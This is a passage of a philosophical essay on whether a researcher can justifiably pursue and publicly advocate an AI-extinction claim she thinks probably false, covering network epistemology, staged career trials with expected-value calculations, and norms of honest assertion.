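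The dispute matters less for endorsement than it first appears. Thorstad grants that there may be epistemic reasons to inquire, so the neglect of the signalling theory can still count in Ellie's favour. Fleisher concedes that someone who calls these reasons practical could use the same ones to defend Connie. They disagree about whether such reasons add up to a separate verdict on what a researcher should do. Nadia doesn't need that verdict. She can learn how to bowl from the rules of bowling, but they don't settle whether she should give up her Thursday evenings for it. When she decides how to spend her working life, the good of the field is one consideration, along with her salary, her family and the harm she might prevent.

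### When a field agrees too soon

The table of ten researchers is based on the assumption that everyone knows how likely each approach is to be right. In practice, researchers learn this from their own and each other's results, and they can all be misled together. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study how this happens. In each round, every simulated scientist chooses between two methods, one slightly better than the other. She uses the one she currently thinks is better, then updates her opinion based on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from.

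In Zollman's model, if all the scientists hear from each other, a run of unlucky early results can turn them all against the better method. Nobody then uses it, so nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. When each scientist hears from only a few others, the group takes longer to agree but is more likely to settle on the better method. Firm initial opinions have a similar effect, because scientists who hold them keep using a method after a few bad results, so it gets a fair test. This is a reason to want committed scientists, not just someone working on each approach. But groups that combine firm opinions with few connections do badly because they stay divided for too long.

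*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, then varied the settings of Zollman's simulations and found that restricting communication helped only when learning was hard, with few scientists, little data in each round, and two methods of almost equal quality. In Zollman's simulations, the methods' success rates had differed by only a tenth of a percentage point. When the problem was easier, restricting communication no longer helped, and well-connected groups reached the right answer faster.

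The historical evidence is also weaker than it once seemed. Zollman used the ulcer case as an illustration. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than a thousand patients, partly because he didn't use the silver stain that would have shown them. On the usual account, this widely read study led researchers to abandon the bacterial theory for a generation. In *Rethinking the History of Peptic Ulcer Disease and Its Relevance for Network Epistemology* (2021), Bartosz Radomski, Dunja Šešelja and Kim Naumann checked the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the theory. The field did give up on a true theory too early, but that doesn't seem to have been caused by too much communication.

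### How crowded is AI safety?

AI safety looks like a small field with a hard problem. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of 600 full-time workers were doing technical AI safety and another 500 were doing governance and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. If the technical workforce has kept doubling every three years, it will reach about 800 at the end of 2026. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that AI safety made up about 2% of AI research published between 2017 and 2022. These figures are all rough because the field has no clear boundary.

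A small field doesn't necessarily benefit from putting more people on every approach, including the unlikely ones. The table gave each person on the right approach an even chance of solving the problem alone, which is far too high for AI safety. Suppose instead that each has a 1% chance, with A and B still at 0.8 and 0.2. Then the first 138 people should all work on A, because each of them adds more to the chance of success there than they would on B. In a field of 800, the best split is about 469 people on A and 331 on B. If each person's chance is only 0.1%, B should get nobody until A has almost 1,400 people, so all 800 should work on A. The case for concentrating on the most likely approach therefore gets stronger as the problem gets harder, and nobody knows how hard AI safety is.

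Real research on AI safety also differs from the model in ways that favour spreading researchers across approaches. Several approaches can be right at once, and a method for detecting deception is more useful if somebody else has found a way to train deception out of AI systems. Researchers have different strengths, so the five-hundredth best person at A might be the third best at B.

A count of people across the whole field doesn't show how unevenly they are spread. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few papers or none on three topics: interactions among many AI systems, systems that are safe by design, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study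 them. They didn't expect the companies to gain much more incentive to work on these topics.

Zollman's results bear on the field in two ways. Inside AI safety, a few hundred people read each other's work within days, the data are often ambiguous, and it's hard to tell whether one technique is slightly better than another. Those are roughly the conditions in which Rosenstock and colleagues found that a group can settle on the wrong method, so a few stubborn people on unfashionable techniques are probably worth having. Between safety researchers and the rest of machine learning, the danger is more likely to be the opposite one. Many people on each side have firm opinions and, judging by Field's survey, the less worried side often hasn't heard the other's basic arguments. This resembles the combination that did badly in Zollman's simulations, and more stubbornness would make it worse. (None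 of this helps with M itself, which nobody can test by trial and error.)

Whether Nadia's view is neglected also depends on where she works. In most machine-learning departments, someone who takes M seriously enough to study the claims behind it is unusual and could add a lot. In an organisation founded to demand a halt, she would be one more person on A. The neglected job there is to look for the best evidence that M is false, and Fleisher's reasons would favour a colleague who did this, even one who thought M was probably true. If Nadia cites the division of labour as her reason for working on M, she should be willing to do that job if she works in such an organisation.

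A neglected topic can also stop being neglected quickly. In 2024, Delaney, Guest and Williams found a gap in research on model organisms. By the end of 2025, several teams, including Betley's and MacDiarmid's, had begun to fill it. Someone who took up the subject in 2024 because hardly anyone was working on it had a good reason then, but would need a different one to stay.

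## Do these distinctions justify building a career on a minority view?

People usually stay in a career after their reason for starting it has gone. Someone who pursues a theory for six months can write up the result and move on, and a field can have a few people working on each of several rival approaches. But Nadia has one working life, and if she spends ten years on AI safety, she gives up whatever else she would have done in that time.

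Unlike a chemist's afternoon on an unlikely hypothesis, a career also changes the person who has to judge whether it is going well. Nadia's salary would come from organisations that exist because people worry about AI, and most of her colleagues would share the worry. After a few years she would think of herself as someone who works on AI safety, and leaving might mean telling her closest friends that she no longer agreed with them.

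So the scientist's justification doesn't carry over as it stands. The field may be worth pursuing by Laudan's rule, and the division of labour may give Nadia a reason to join it, but neither accounts for what she would give up. It would be more useful to borrow scientists' habit of trying something for a while and dropping it if the results are poor.

### One year before ten

Suppose that Nadia would give up 10 units of value by working on M for ten years, counting lost income and the good she would have done in another job. The work produces 50 units if M is true and nothing if it is false. At her credence of 0.15, the expected value is 0.15 × 50 − 10 = −2.5, so she shouldn't commit to the ten years.

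But she could try the work for one year, at a cost of 1, and see what she learns. Suppose the year produces a good sign with probability 0.8 if M is true and 0.2 if M is false. (The sign is good only in the sense that it favours continuing. It might be that every method of correcting misaligned models fails as the models get more capable.) Before she starts, the probabilities are:

| | Good sign | Bad sign |
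|---|---|---|
| M is true | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| M is false | 0.17 | 0.68 |

She plans to continue for the other nine years, at a further cost of 9, only if the sign is good. She has a 0.29 chance of continuing and a 0.12 chance of getting the 50, so the plan is worth 0.12 × 50 − 0.29 × 9 − 1 = +2.39.

After a good sign, her credence in M is 0.12 / 0.29, or about 0.41. She still thinks M is probably false, but she is right to continue, because a credence of 9/50, or 0.18, is enough to justify the remaining nine years. She never has to believe or accept M.

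The result depends most on whether Nadia would really stop after a bad sign, which she can't learn from the calculation. If she would always carry on, the trial is just the first of the ten years, and the plan is again worth −2.5. If she would carry on after half of all bad signs, the plan is worth slightly less than zero.

Her starting credence also matters. Below about 0.08, even the trial isn't worthwhile. Above about 0.47, she should carry on whatever the trial shows, so she doesn't need one. Alice Blair may be in something like that position. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* (2025) reports that Blair left MIT for a job at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, because she feared she might not live to graduate, and that she has no plans to go back. She expects extinction in "a large majority of the scenarios". Somebody with that belief can explain her choice without Cohen or Laudan, but she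 needs to be right about her credence because she has no plan for finding out that it was too high.

### What a year can reveal

A sign four times as likely if M is true as if it is false would be remarkably informative. Even calling Betley's result twice as likely if M is true seemed generous earlier, and nobody can test M itself. With a weaker sign, which appears with probability 0.6 if M is true and 0.4 if it is false, the plan is worth −0.37. Nadia would be lucky to learn even that much about M in her first year, since she would spend most of it learning the job.

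She would learn much more about herself. Suppose there is a one in four chance that she is well suited to the work. If she is, and M is true, her ten years bring 200; otherwise they bring nothing. Committing herself at the start is still worth −2.5. But if one year is enough to show whether she is suited, continuing only if she is suited is worth 0.25 × (0.15 × 200 − 9) − 1 = 4.25. This plan is better than the first, and her credence in M stays at 0.15 throughout.

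Current career advice is mostly about trials of this second kind. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) describes the career-advice charity's decision to concentrate on advanced AI as "taking a bet" that might not pay off. In an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, its co-founder Benjamin Todd said he thinks people can often move into AI safety within months. He advises them to take a crash course, talk to as many people in the field as they can, apply for jobs and fellowships, and then reassess. Anyone who gets no offers, he says, can spend a year or two learning a useful skill somewhere else, or help from their existing job.

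Todd also advises most people against planning as if nothing after the next three years matters, since a new graduate could do far more good after ten years of working her way up in government. Todd's advice is sensible, but job offers show whether employers in the field want someone and are very weak evidence about whether the field is right to be worried. A person could follow all of this advice, reassess every year, and never ask whether she should leave because the danger is smaller than she had thought.

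Even evidence about fit can be misleading. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026), a software developer in Canada with a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford describes deciding in early 2023 to help machine-learning researchers and policymakers understand each other. The developer took a master's degree in international affairs, partly funded by scholarships, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, did a government internship, and sent a senior official regular summaries of safety research. People in the field repeatedly said the developer sounded well qualified. The developer applied for every relevant government job, and to every organisation with openings that was connected to the International AI Safety Report, but got no interviews and stopped after a year.

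Nearly everybody gets such praise. Encouraging someone over coffee takes a researcher no effort, whereas an interview takes up an employer's time, so Nadia should give much more weight to interviews, offers and requests for further work. The trial also took more than three years. In the first example, a trial that took three of the ten years and cost 3 would reduce the plan's value from 2.39 to 0.97, and one that took more than about four years would make it negative. The developer doesn't expect to regret the attempt, and thinks that for some people to help with AI, many have to try and fail. That may be true, and it's a good reason for the field to encourage people to try, but each person still has to decide whether the attempt is worth it to them.

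### Judging the field from inside it

Most of the people best placed to tell Nadia how her trial is going think the work is important. A data scientist in Finland wrote in 2022 about trying for years to form an opinion on AI risk. She belonged to a local group in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of her friends there thought AI safety was crucial. She avoided the question by telling herself first that she didn't know enough, and later that she wasn't talented enough to work on it anyway. Then she read two of the standard books. One made her take the risk less seriously, and the other persuaded her that people could study the problem sensibly.

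Next she joined a course on AI safety, where she noticed that she had begun to play a character in discussions, someone more confident who used the right jargon and talked about what "we" should work on. Afterwards she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. The arguments she heard changed this character's opinions but not her own. She was also afraid of both possible answers. If AI risk was important, her old teachers and colleagues were wrong, and if it wasn't, she might have to leave a movement she loved. She finally asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she gave up on the question, and they said yes. She was still undecided at the end of her account.

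If Nadia's year went like this, she would learn how well she could imitate a safety researcher. She could do what the data scientist did and ask her friends the awkward question at the start, when the answer could still make it easier to leave. She could also stay in touch with sceptical colleagues from her old job and ask them what they think of her results.

In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris recalls that a quick argument convinced him safety research was useful: superintelligence would be a big deal, nobody knew what goal to give it, so it might be worth finding out. Ten years later he still accepted the conclusion, but he could see that the argument had skipped several steps. For instance, it hadn't ruled out that useful work might be impossible until people knew what kind of technology would produce superintelligence.

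Shlegeris thinks it's fine to act on an argument you haven't fully checked, provided you know which parts you haven't checked. He compares this to the proof-checking language Lean, in which a mathematician can write "sorry" in place of a missing step and continue with the rest of the proof. Writing "sorry" is quite close to acceptance, because the mathematician uses the missing step as a premise without having established it. But she normally expects to fill the gap, while Nadia expects M to turn out false. Nadia could still write down the steps between her daily work and a good outcome, and mark each one she is taking on trust. Shlegeris once asked a safety researcher how a project would help if it went as well as possible, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it.

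In the discussion of the essay, a commenter called Linch compared the effective altruism movement to a start-up. Investors can tolerate failures as long as their portfolio does well, and perhaps the world should treat its movements for doing good as a portfolio too. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that a start-up is eventually tested against reality, whereas doing good and attracting money are only weakly connected. A start-up with a bad product runs out of cash, but people who are wrong about how to do good may keep attracting money and talent for years. So Nadia can't count on failure to end her career, and her own plan has to include when to stop.

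### Investigating a view and banking on it

Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), defends a strong form of conciliationism, on which your own opinion should count no more than that of any equally competent person. Lewis considers the objection that some people have a talent for being right when the experts are wrong. He compares them to venture capitalists because their bold guesses succeed more often than chance would predict but still usually fail. He thinks even someone with an excellent record of this kind should investigate an unorthodox idea further but "bank on the consensus view" in the meantime.

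A year's trial counts as looking into M, while ten years spent on nothing else looks much like relying on it. But Nadia had already taken other people's opinions into account when she reached her credence of 0.15, and the consensus on AI risk isn't that the risk is zero. A person can act on a 5% chance of disaster by buying insurance. Her choice depends on how far she has really moved towards the experts' view. If her credence should have come down to 0.05, the one-year plan is worth −1.07 and she should stay in her job.

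Lewis's advice is most useful at the end of the trial. People overrate evidence they found themselves, so he says your credence should match what you expect experts would think if they saw it too. He says the natural way to test that forecast is to publish the evidence and see how they respond. Suppose Nadia gets her good sign and feels that M now has a probability of 0.41. Before she commits to nine more years, she should show the result to researchers outside the safety field. If they hardly change their minds, she should lower her estimate, and if it falls below 0.18, she should leave.

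He also accepts that a field in which everybody deferred would never discover anything. He proposes that people keep their own reading of the arguments separate from their credence, and work on an idea they think is probably a dead end because somebody in the field may find a better path. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* similarly suggests that explorers defer to others about which questions are worth investigating, but not about the answers. Nadia could take advice from experienced researchers on what to study without taking on their credence in extinction.

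Lewis doubts that many people can spend their lives this way. Most researchers who make big discoveries may have to be overconfident. If so, he thinks communities should try to limit the damage from overconfidence rather than celebrate it. If he is right, a long career on M is likely to raise Nadia's credence in it whatever the evidence. Working in short stages with outside checks is her best protection, though it may not be enough.

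### Believing in a project

Some people in AI safety would say that Nadia is looking for the wrong attitude, because believing in the work is what keeps anyone going for ten years. Anna Salamon tries to make sense of this phrase in *Believing In* (2024). She had asked people at a rationality workshop to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment", and she decided that they weren't confused. An ordinary belief is like a bet on something the belief doesn't affect, whereas believing in a bakery, a novel or a friend is more like backing a Kickstarter project, because the backing helps bring about the result.

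In one of her examples, she believes in finishing a difficult email in three hours, which helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence, but predicts that it will take longer. She learned to separate believing in something from predicting it by playing about twenty hours of hard games, which she tried wholeheartedly to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't.

Salamon also distinguishes this attitude from deception by asking whether a speaker's words would still have their intended effect if listeners could see exactly how she came to say them. A chief executive trying to attract staff would fail this test if she exaggerated her company's forecasts, but would pass if she sincerely said, "this is the plan I'm putting my effort into, and I think it deserves yours".

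Several readers thought she was describing something familiar. One reviewer suggested that "I believe in X" is an ordinary belief that investing in X will do good, plus a public commitment to it, and that the email example contains some plain self-deception. Another commenter would rather say "support" and drop the religious overtones. A third had worried that the idea would spread because it was catchy rather than useful, but was using it often two years later.

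The reviewer's reduction seems right, and for Nadia it is an improvement. If believing in her work includes an ordinary belief that the work will do good, evidence against that belief is a reason to stop, however committed she feels. The same analysis implies that she can believe in her project but not in M, because her effort can help a method for detecting deception succeed but can't make M true, and she presumably doesn't want M to be true. She can therefore believe in the project wholeheartedly and leave her credence in M at 0.15.

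### What the work is good for if M is false

The calculations so far have treated a career in AI safety as a bet on M, but most jobs in the field are not. If M is true, only an enforced halt prevents extinction, so a better way of training models to be honest would not prevent it by itself. At most, it could make good use of the time that a halt provides. A researcher who improves safety training is, if anything, betting against M, because technical safety research is most valuable if AI is dangerous but developers can deal with the danger without a halt, which would make M false.

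Other work is useful whether or not M is true. Protecting AI systems from theft, testing them before release and investigating accidents would be worth doing even if AI never did anything worse than help criminals. If Nadia gives up 10 to do ten years of such work, and it brings 12 whether M is true or false, its net value is 2 at any credence, so she doesn't need to settle on an exact figure. 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* (2025) can therefore urge people to consider focusing their careers on these risks without asking them to take a stand on M. One of its reasons is that fewer than 10,000 people work on the risks full-time.

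*Switching to AI Safety* (Irpan, 2024) describes a move of this sort. Alex Irpan had spent eight years on robotics at Google when he joined Google DeepMind's safety team in the summer of 2024. He had once worked through a list of questions about AI going badly wrong and estimated the probability at about 2%, which he thought was high enough to be worth looking at. But he also wanted a change, had always cared more about how agents choose actions than about robots, and expected software agents to reach the real world before robots did. He had enough savings or prospects to be all right if the move went badly, and he said he would reconsider if progress in AI stalled. Irpan denied that he was calculating expected utilities. He didn't need to, because he risked so little by changing jobs and would probably have enjoyed the work even if he had put the probability at zero.

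A career spent inquiring into M is different again, because it can succeed by showing that the claims behind M are false. Pursuit-worthiness and Fleisher's inquisitive reasons help Nadia most here. She can also spread her risk over several projects. In *Reflections on AISI*, a look back on work at the UK AI Security Institute, Geoffrey Irving plans to focus next on alignment through a portfolio of different bets, none of them "all that likely to work". If the bets are different enough, a researcher can expect each one to fail and still have a fair chance that one succeeds.

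Research can do harm, though, even when the worry behind it is justified. *What just happened?* (2026) argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI capabilities over the past decade, and helped the three leading companies race ahead in the name of safety. Irpan knew of the same complaint. Safety-motivated researchers worked out the scaling laws that now guide the training of frontier models, and methods for making models follow human preferences led to ChatGPT. Suppose that in the one-year plan, if M is true, Nadia's work has a one in five chance of doing 50 units of harm instead of 50 units of good. The expected benefit if M is true then falls from 50 to 30, and the value of the whole plan from 2.39 to just below zero.

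The remaining careers are useful only, or almost only, if M is true, such as becoming an expert in enforcing a permanent halt. Some of the skills would transfer to other jobs, but if M were false, the work would lose its main purpose and its success could do serious damage. A contributor to *Expanding EA's AI builder community* describes quitting a job in AI governance because they grew uneasy about helping to impose permanent restrictions on a technology people were only beginning to understand. For a career like this, Nadia does need the staged plan, a sign that bears on M itself, and a date on which she will decide whether to go on. She would also have to persuade other people to agree to the halt while thinking that M is probably false.

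## Can someone honestly campaign for a view they do not believe?

Suppose a television presenter asks Nadia why governments should halt frontier AI training, and she answers, "Because otherwise AI will kill everyone." Viewers will assume she believes this, but she thinks it is probably false. She might defend herself by saying that campaigners, like lawyers, may assert things they don't believe. Several philosophers have defended researchers in much the same way.

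### What listeners expect

Timothy Williamson argues that you should assert a claim only if you know it. This knowledge norm is the best-known account of what a speaker owes her listeners. It explains why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any statement. Since nobody can know something without believing it, the norm also explains why it seems dishonest to assert what you don't believe.

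Other philosophers think people can properly assert things they don't know. *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright 2021) sorts the proposed norms into those that require a claim to be true, those that require it to be justified, and those that require the speaker to believe it. By Nadia's own estimate M is probably untrue, her evidence doesn't justify it, and she doesn't believe it. Jennifer Lackey allows people to assert some things they don't believe. For example, a creationist teacher may teach evolution because the evidence supports it. But that exception doesn't help Nadia, because she thinks the evidence is against M.

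### Two roles for assertions in research

Researchers often break these norms too. Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford, and his colleagues published the claim that people domesticated dogs twice, and Larson kept defending it to journalists. When asked how confident he was, he said that "7 out of 10" would be a bold answer.

In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher argues that Larson did nothing wrong, because assertions have two roles in research. Evidential assertions add to the information everyone in a field can rely on. If a biologist called Gerry reports the result of a DNA test on fossil dogs, her colleagues will usually take her word for it, so she needs very good grounds. Advocacy assertions propose answers to questions the field is still debating. When Gerry concludes that people domesticated dogs twice, she expects her colleagues to dispute it, and she only has to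 endorse the claim, not believe it.

Fleisher also explains why a flat assertion is useful here. To assert something is to propose adding it to what everyone in the conversation takes for granted, and the proposal succeeds if nobody objects. A colleague who thinks people domesticated dogs only once therefore has to object, and among scientists she also has to give reasons. The field then has a debate it might not have had if Gerry had kept her theory to herself.

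Dang and Bright give the example of the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print between 1907 and 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consist mainly of material particles, although he knew that most of the evidence favoured a rival theory. In 1908 he wrote to *Nature* about "the experimental proof of the material nature of the γ rays". In a private letter two years later, he called his theory the best model available and said he had no right to claim more. An experiment in 1912 refuted it. Dang and Bright think Bragg behaved as a scientist should, since researchers can't divide their labour among rival theories if they may publish only what the total evidence supports.

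In *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, Plakias argues that philosophers may publish conclusions they do not believe. A rule requiring belief would penalise modest people, who take disagreement as a reason for doubt, and favour arrogant ones. Readers also do not need the author to believe her conclusion, because they have her argument. Journals hide authors' names from reviewers for the same reason. Critics reply that an author who doubts her conclusion usually has a reason, and that she withholds evidence if she does not share that reason. Basu, in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, compares academics with journalists and thinks that pressure to publish corrupts both.

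### Is advocacy without belief insincere?

Fleisher answers the charge of insincerity by arguing that sincerity means intending not to deceive, which doesn't always require belief. If you tell a guest "Go home!" while wanting him to stay, you are insincere even if you believe he will go. At a conference where everyone understands that speakers may endorse theories without believing them, an advocate who doesn't believe her theory doesn't mislead anyone.

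Fleisher concedes that a claim may reach people the speaker didn't have in mind, which philosophers call context collapse. He thinks that the benefits of debate outweigh the occasional confusion this causes, and that researchers should teach outsiders how academic advocacy works.

Gerry would still sound absurd if she said, "People domesticated dogs twice, but I don't believe it." Fleisher says this is partly because nobody could coherently believe both halves. The admission would also undermine her advocacy, just as a defence lawyer would harm her client by telling the jury, "My client is innocent, but I don't believe that."

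A defense lawyer doesn't have to say whether she believes her client. Jurors know she would argue for him either way, and they hear the prosecutor's reply and the evidence for themselves.

### From the courtroom to the news

None of these philosophers defends what Nadia said on television. Fleisher holds that endorsement cannot justify policy advice. Dang and Bright exclude statements to the public and policymakers from their argument, and Plakias writes only about philosophy. In an article for Nautilus, Dang and Bright acknowledge that many people expect researchers at least to believe what they publish.

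Nadia could reply that viewers know campaigners exaggerate and allow for it, and to some extent they probably do. But unlike lawyers, who often represent people they would not have chosen, campaigners choose their causes, usually because they believe in them. So a viewer who hears Nadia say that AI will kill everyone may suspect her of being a fanatic, but is unlikely to guess that she puts the chance at 15%.

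A viewer also can't object, so the process that makes Gerry's assertion useful doesn't work. The presenter may challenge Nadia, but a ten-second clip won't include the challenge. Some campaigns reach people through presenters they already trust. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube series *SciShow* that got 1.8 million views. Those viewers may find it even harder to tell who is vouching for what.

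In the public dispute that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, both sides assumed that his warning about AI would be worth much less if the speakers didn't believe it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was no marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that "we really do earnestly believe" it. Critics accused the company of using fear to sell itself to investors.

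To repair her answer by disclosing her real view, Nadia would have to reach the same people at the same time, so a note on her website wouldn't be enough. She would also have to include her credence, since listeners couldn't infer from "I'm speaking as a campaigner" that she thinks M is probably false. But if she says on air, "AI will kill everyone unless we stop, though I think that's probably false," she sounds as absurd as Gerry, so she needs a different message.

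### Three things Nadia could say

Suppose Nadia tells a viewer "M is true" when his credence in M is 0.05. He takes her to be informed and honest, and thinks such a person is four times as likely to assert M if it is true as if it is false. His odds go from 5:95 to 20:95, so his credence rises to about 0.17, which is higher than Nadia's own. If a second campaigner says the same and he treats her as independent, it rises to about 0.46. But both women would have said this whatever they thought of M, so their assertions are not evidence for it. If he had known that, he would have stayed at 0.05.

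Nadia could say "M is true" in a formal debate where the organisers had assigned her that side, because the audience would know why she was saying it. Saying it on the news would be deceptive, even if her motives were good. The engineer who half-suspects LeCun is right would be equally deceptive if he said on television that AI is harmless.

Suppose Nadia says, "I give M about 15%, and that is enough to act." The first half is an evidential assertion about her own mind, which she is in a very good position to make. The second half is an advocacy claim that listeners can assess for themselves, but she should say which action she means, because a 15% chance may be enough to justify more research without being enough to justify a halt.

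People could still mistake the 15% for Nadia's probability of extinction. If she thinks an enforced halt is 20% likely whether or not M is true, her probability of extinction by this route is 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.12. Listeners may also think somebody has measured the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while other people hear it as they would a figure for aircraft safety.

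Nadia could give a fuller version and believe every sentence of it: "I think we'll probably be all right. But unless governments stop this race, I think there's about a one in seven chance that AI kills everyone. That's a judgement, not a measurement, and most AI researchers would probably go lower. I still think the risk is far too high."

A probability well below half is less stirring than "AI will kill everyone", but it can still alarm people. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, and his post helped to turn Coxon's resignation into an international story. But according to Axios, many people treated the post as a gaffe or a marketing ploy, and Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treated it as a threat. Part of the reason for these reactions must be that Hubinger, unlike Nadia, works for a company that is building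 the technology.

**"Our organisation's position is M."** Groups can hold positions that their members don't. Margaret Gilbert's *Modelling Collective Belief* (1987) argues that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, whatever each of them thinks privately. A member who disagrees can still say so if she makes clear that she is speaking for herself. K. Brad Wray's reply, *Collective Belief and Acceptance* (2001), argues that these group views are acceptance rather than belief, since groups adopt them to suit their goals.

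A group can honestly reach a position that most of its members reject. Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Suppose a three-person board votes on whether AI will escape human control without a halt, and on whether it will kill everyone if it escapes. Ann says yes to both, Ben only to the first, and Carla only to the second. Each claim passes by two votes to one, and together they imply M, but only Ann believes M.

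So Nadia's third message may be true, and people are used to spokespeople speaking for an organisation. But a case in Lackey's *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) shows what can go wrong. The directors of a tobacco company all know that smoking is dangerous, but for financial reasons they agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is safe. On Gilbert's account, the company seems to believe this, so its advertisements aren't lies. Lackey thinks this is a good reason to reject the account.

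If everyone in Nadia's organisation has a credence of about 0.15 in M and they adopt it because it makes a better slogan, they are doing the same thing for a better cause. The public will take "our position is M" to mean "we have looked into this and concluded that M is true". The organisation could instead say, "We plan on the assumption that M is true, because we think the risk is too high to ignore", which describes what its members have accepted and why. When a journalist asks Nadia what she herself thinks, she has to answer 15%. The organisation should change its slogan if that answer would embarrass it.

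### The argument over candour

Campaigners have argued among themselves about how blunt to be. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that people worried about AI should say what they believe, loudly and often. He says listeners take a danger less seriously if the speaker seems ashamed of mentioning it.

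Soares's main evidence is the response to the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. That is impressive for a book with such a title, but Soares admits that most of the elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment. And since both authors believe what they wrote, their success can't show that bluntness would work for someone who doesn't believe what they are saying.

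In the replies to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Shlegeris objected to presenting a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners may feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid, or may not feel free to disagree. Soares answered that he wasn't advising anyone to feign certainty. One of his examples of a courageous statement is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." Nadia couldn't honestly say that to an American audience, because heart disease causes about one American death in five.

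Soares also suspects that people who argue about whether the risk is 25% or 90% lose sight of their own certainty that the race to build superintelligence is reckless. If Nadia is sure of that, she can say it without hedging. Another commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* doubted that this was so easy. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, the commenter wrote, a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse, so "this is ridiculous and should stop" isn't an honest message unless it specifies how to stop. The commenter compared it to the Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime and did not get what they had hoped for.

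Soares and his critic would both steer Nadia away from claiming that M is true. Soares would want her to find a claim she firmly believes and say it plainly, and his critic would want her to be specific about the remedy.

### Does sounding certain work?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

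Everyone in the hall heard the same confident speaker, so the survey can't separate the effect of his certainty from that of his arguments. The audience had also chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. But the people whose views changed most were the ones least able to check what he said, and their confidence in their answers also rose most. If that pattern is general, a campaigner who overstates her view will mislead newcomers more than anyone else.

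Experiments on other topics have had mixed results. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found that people preferred advisers who sounded confident, but did not rate advice lower merely because it included a probability. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that mock jurors believed confident witnesses more at first, but that the witnesses lost this advantage when they turned out to be wrong about something they had been sure of. Saying "I give M about 15%" without embarrassment would fit both findings quite well.

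Other tests suggest that the content of a warning matters at least as much as its tone. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the appeal to expert opinion did worst of the arguments tested, which casts some doubt on Soares's advice to cite Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* describes focus groups in which people found catastrophic risk plausible only after hearing about a real case of harm.

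A huge audience does not show that a campaigner has found the right tone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Coxon's post got over 100 million views, while a very similar post by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million. By 2026 Americans were already angry about data centres. Lichtenberg also mentions availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Campaigners who repeat M without believing it would contribute to such a cascade.

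### Saying less than you believe

Some people who do believe M, or something close to it, make the opposite mistake by understating their fears. Soares describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Coxon similarly complained that AI executives tone down their language in the press and admit their fear in private.

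A guest who worries mainly about extinction and talks only about nuclear material may say nothing false. But the official will reasonably infer that the nuclear risk is the worst she expects. If enough people leave out their main worry in this way, the public will underestimate how many informed people fear extinction, just as it would overestimate the number if enough people like Nadia asserted M.

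A campaigner can be honest without mentioning her worst fear in every conversation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that harms closer to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise public concern about AI more than extinction does. Someone who believes M and also cares about jobs can honestly give a talk about jobs. She misleads people if she asks them to support a measure against extinction and lets them think it is about employment.

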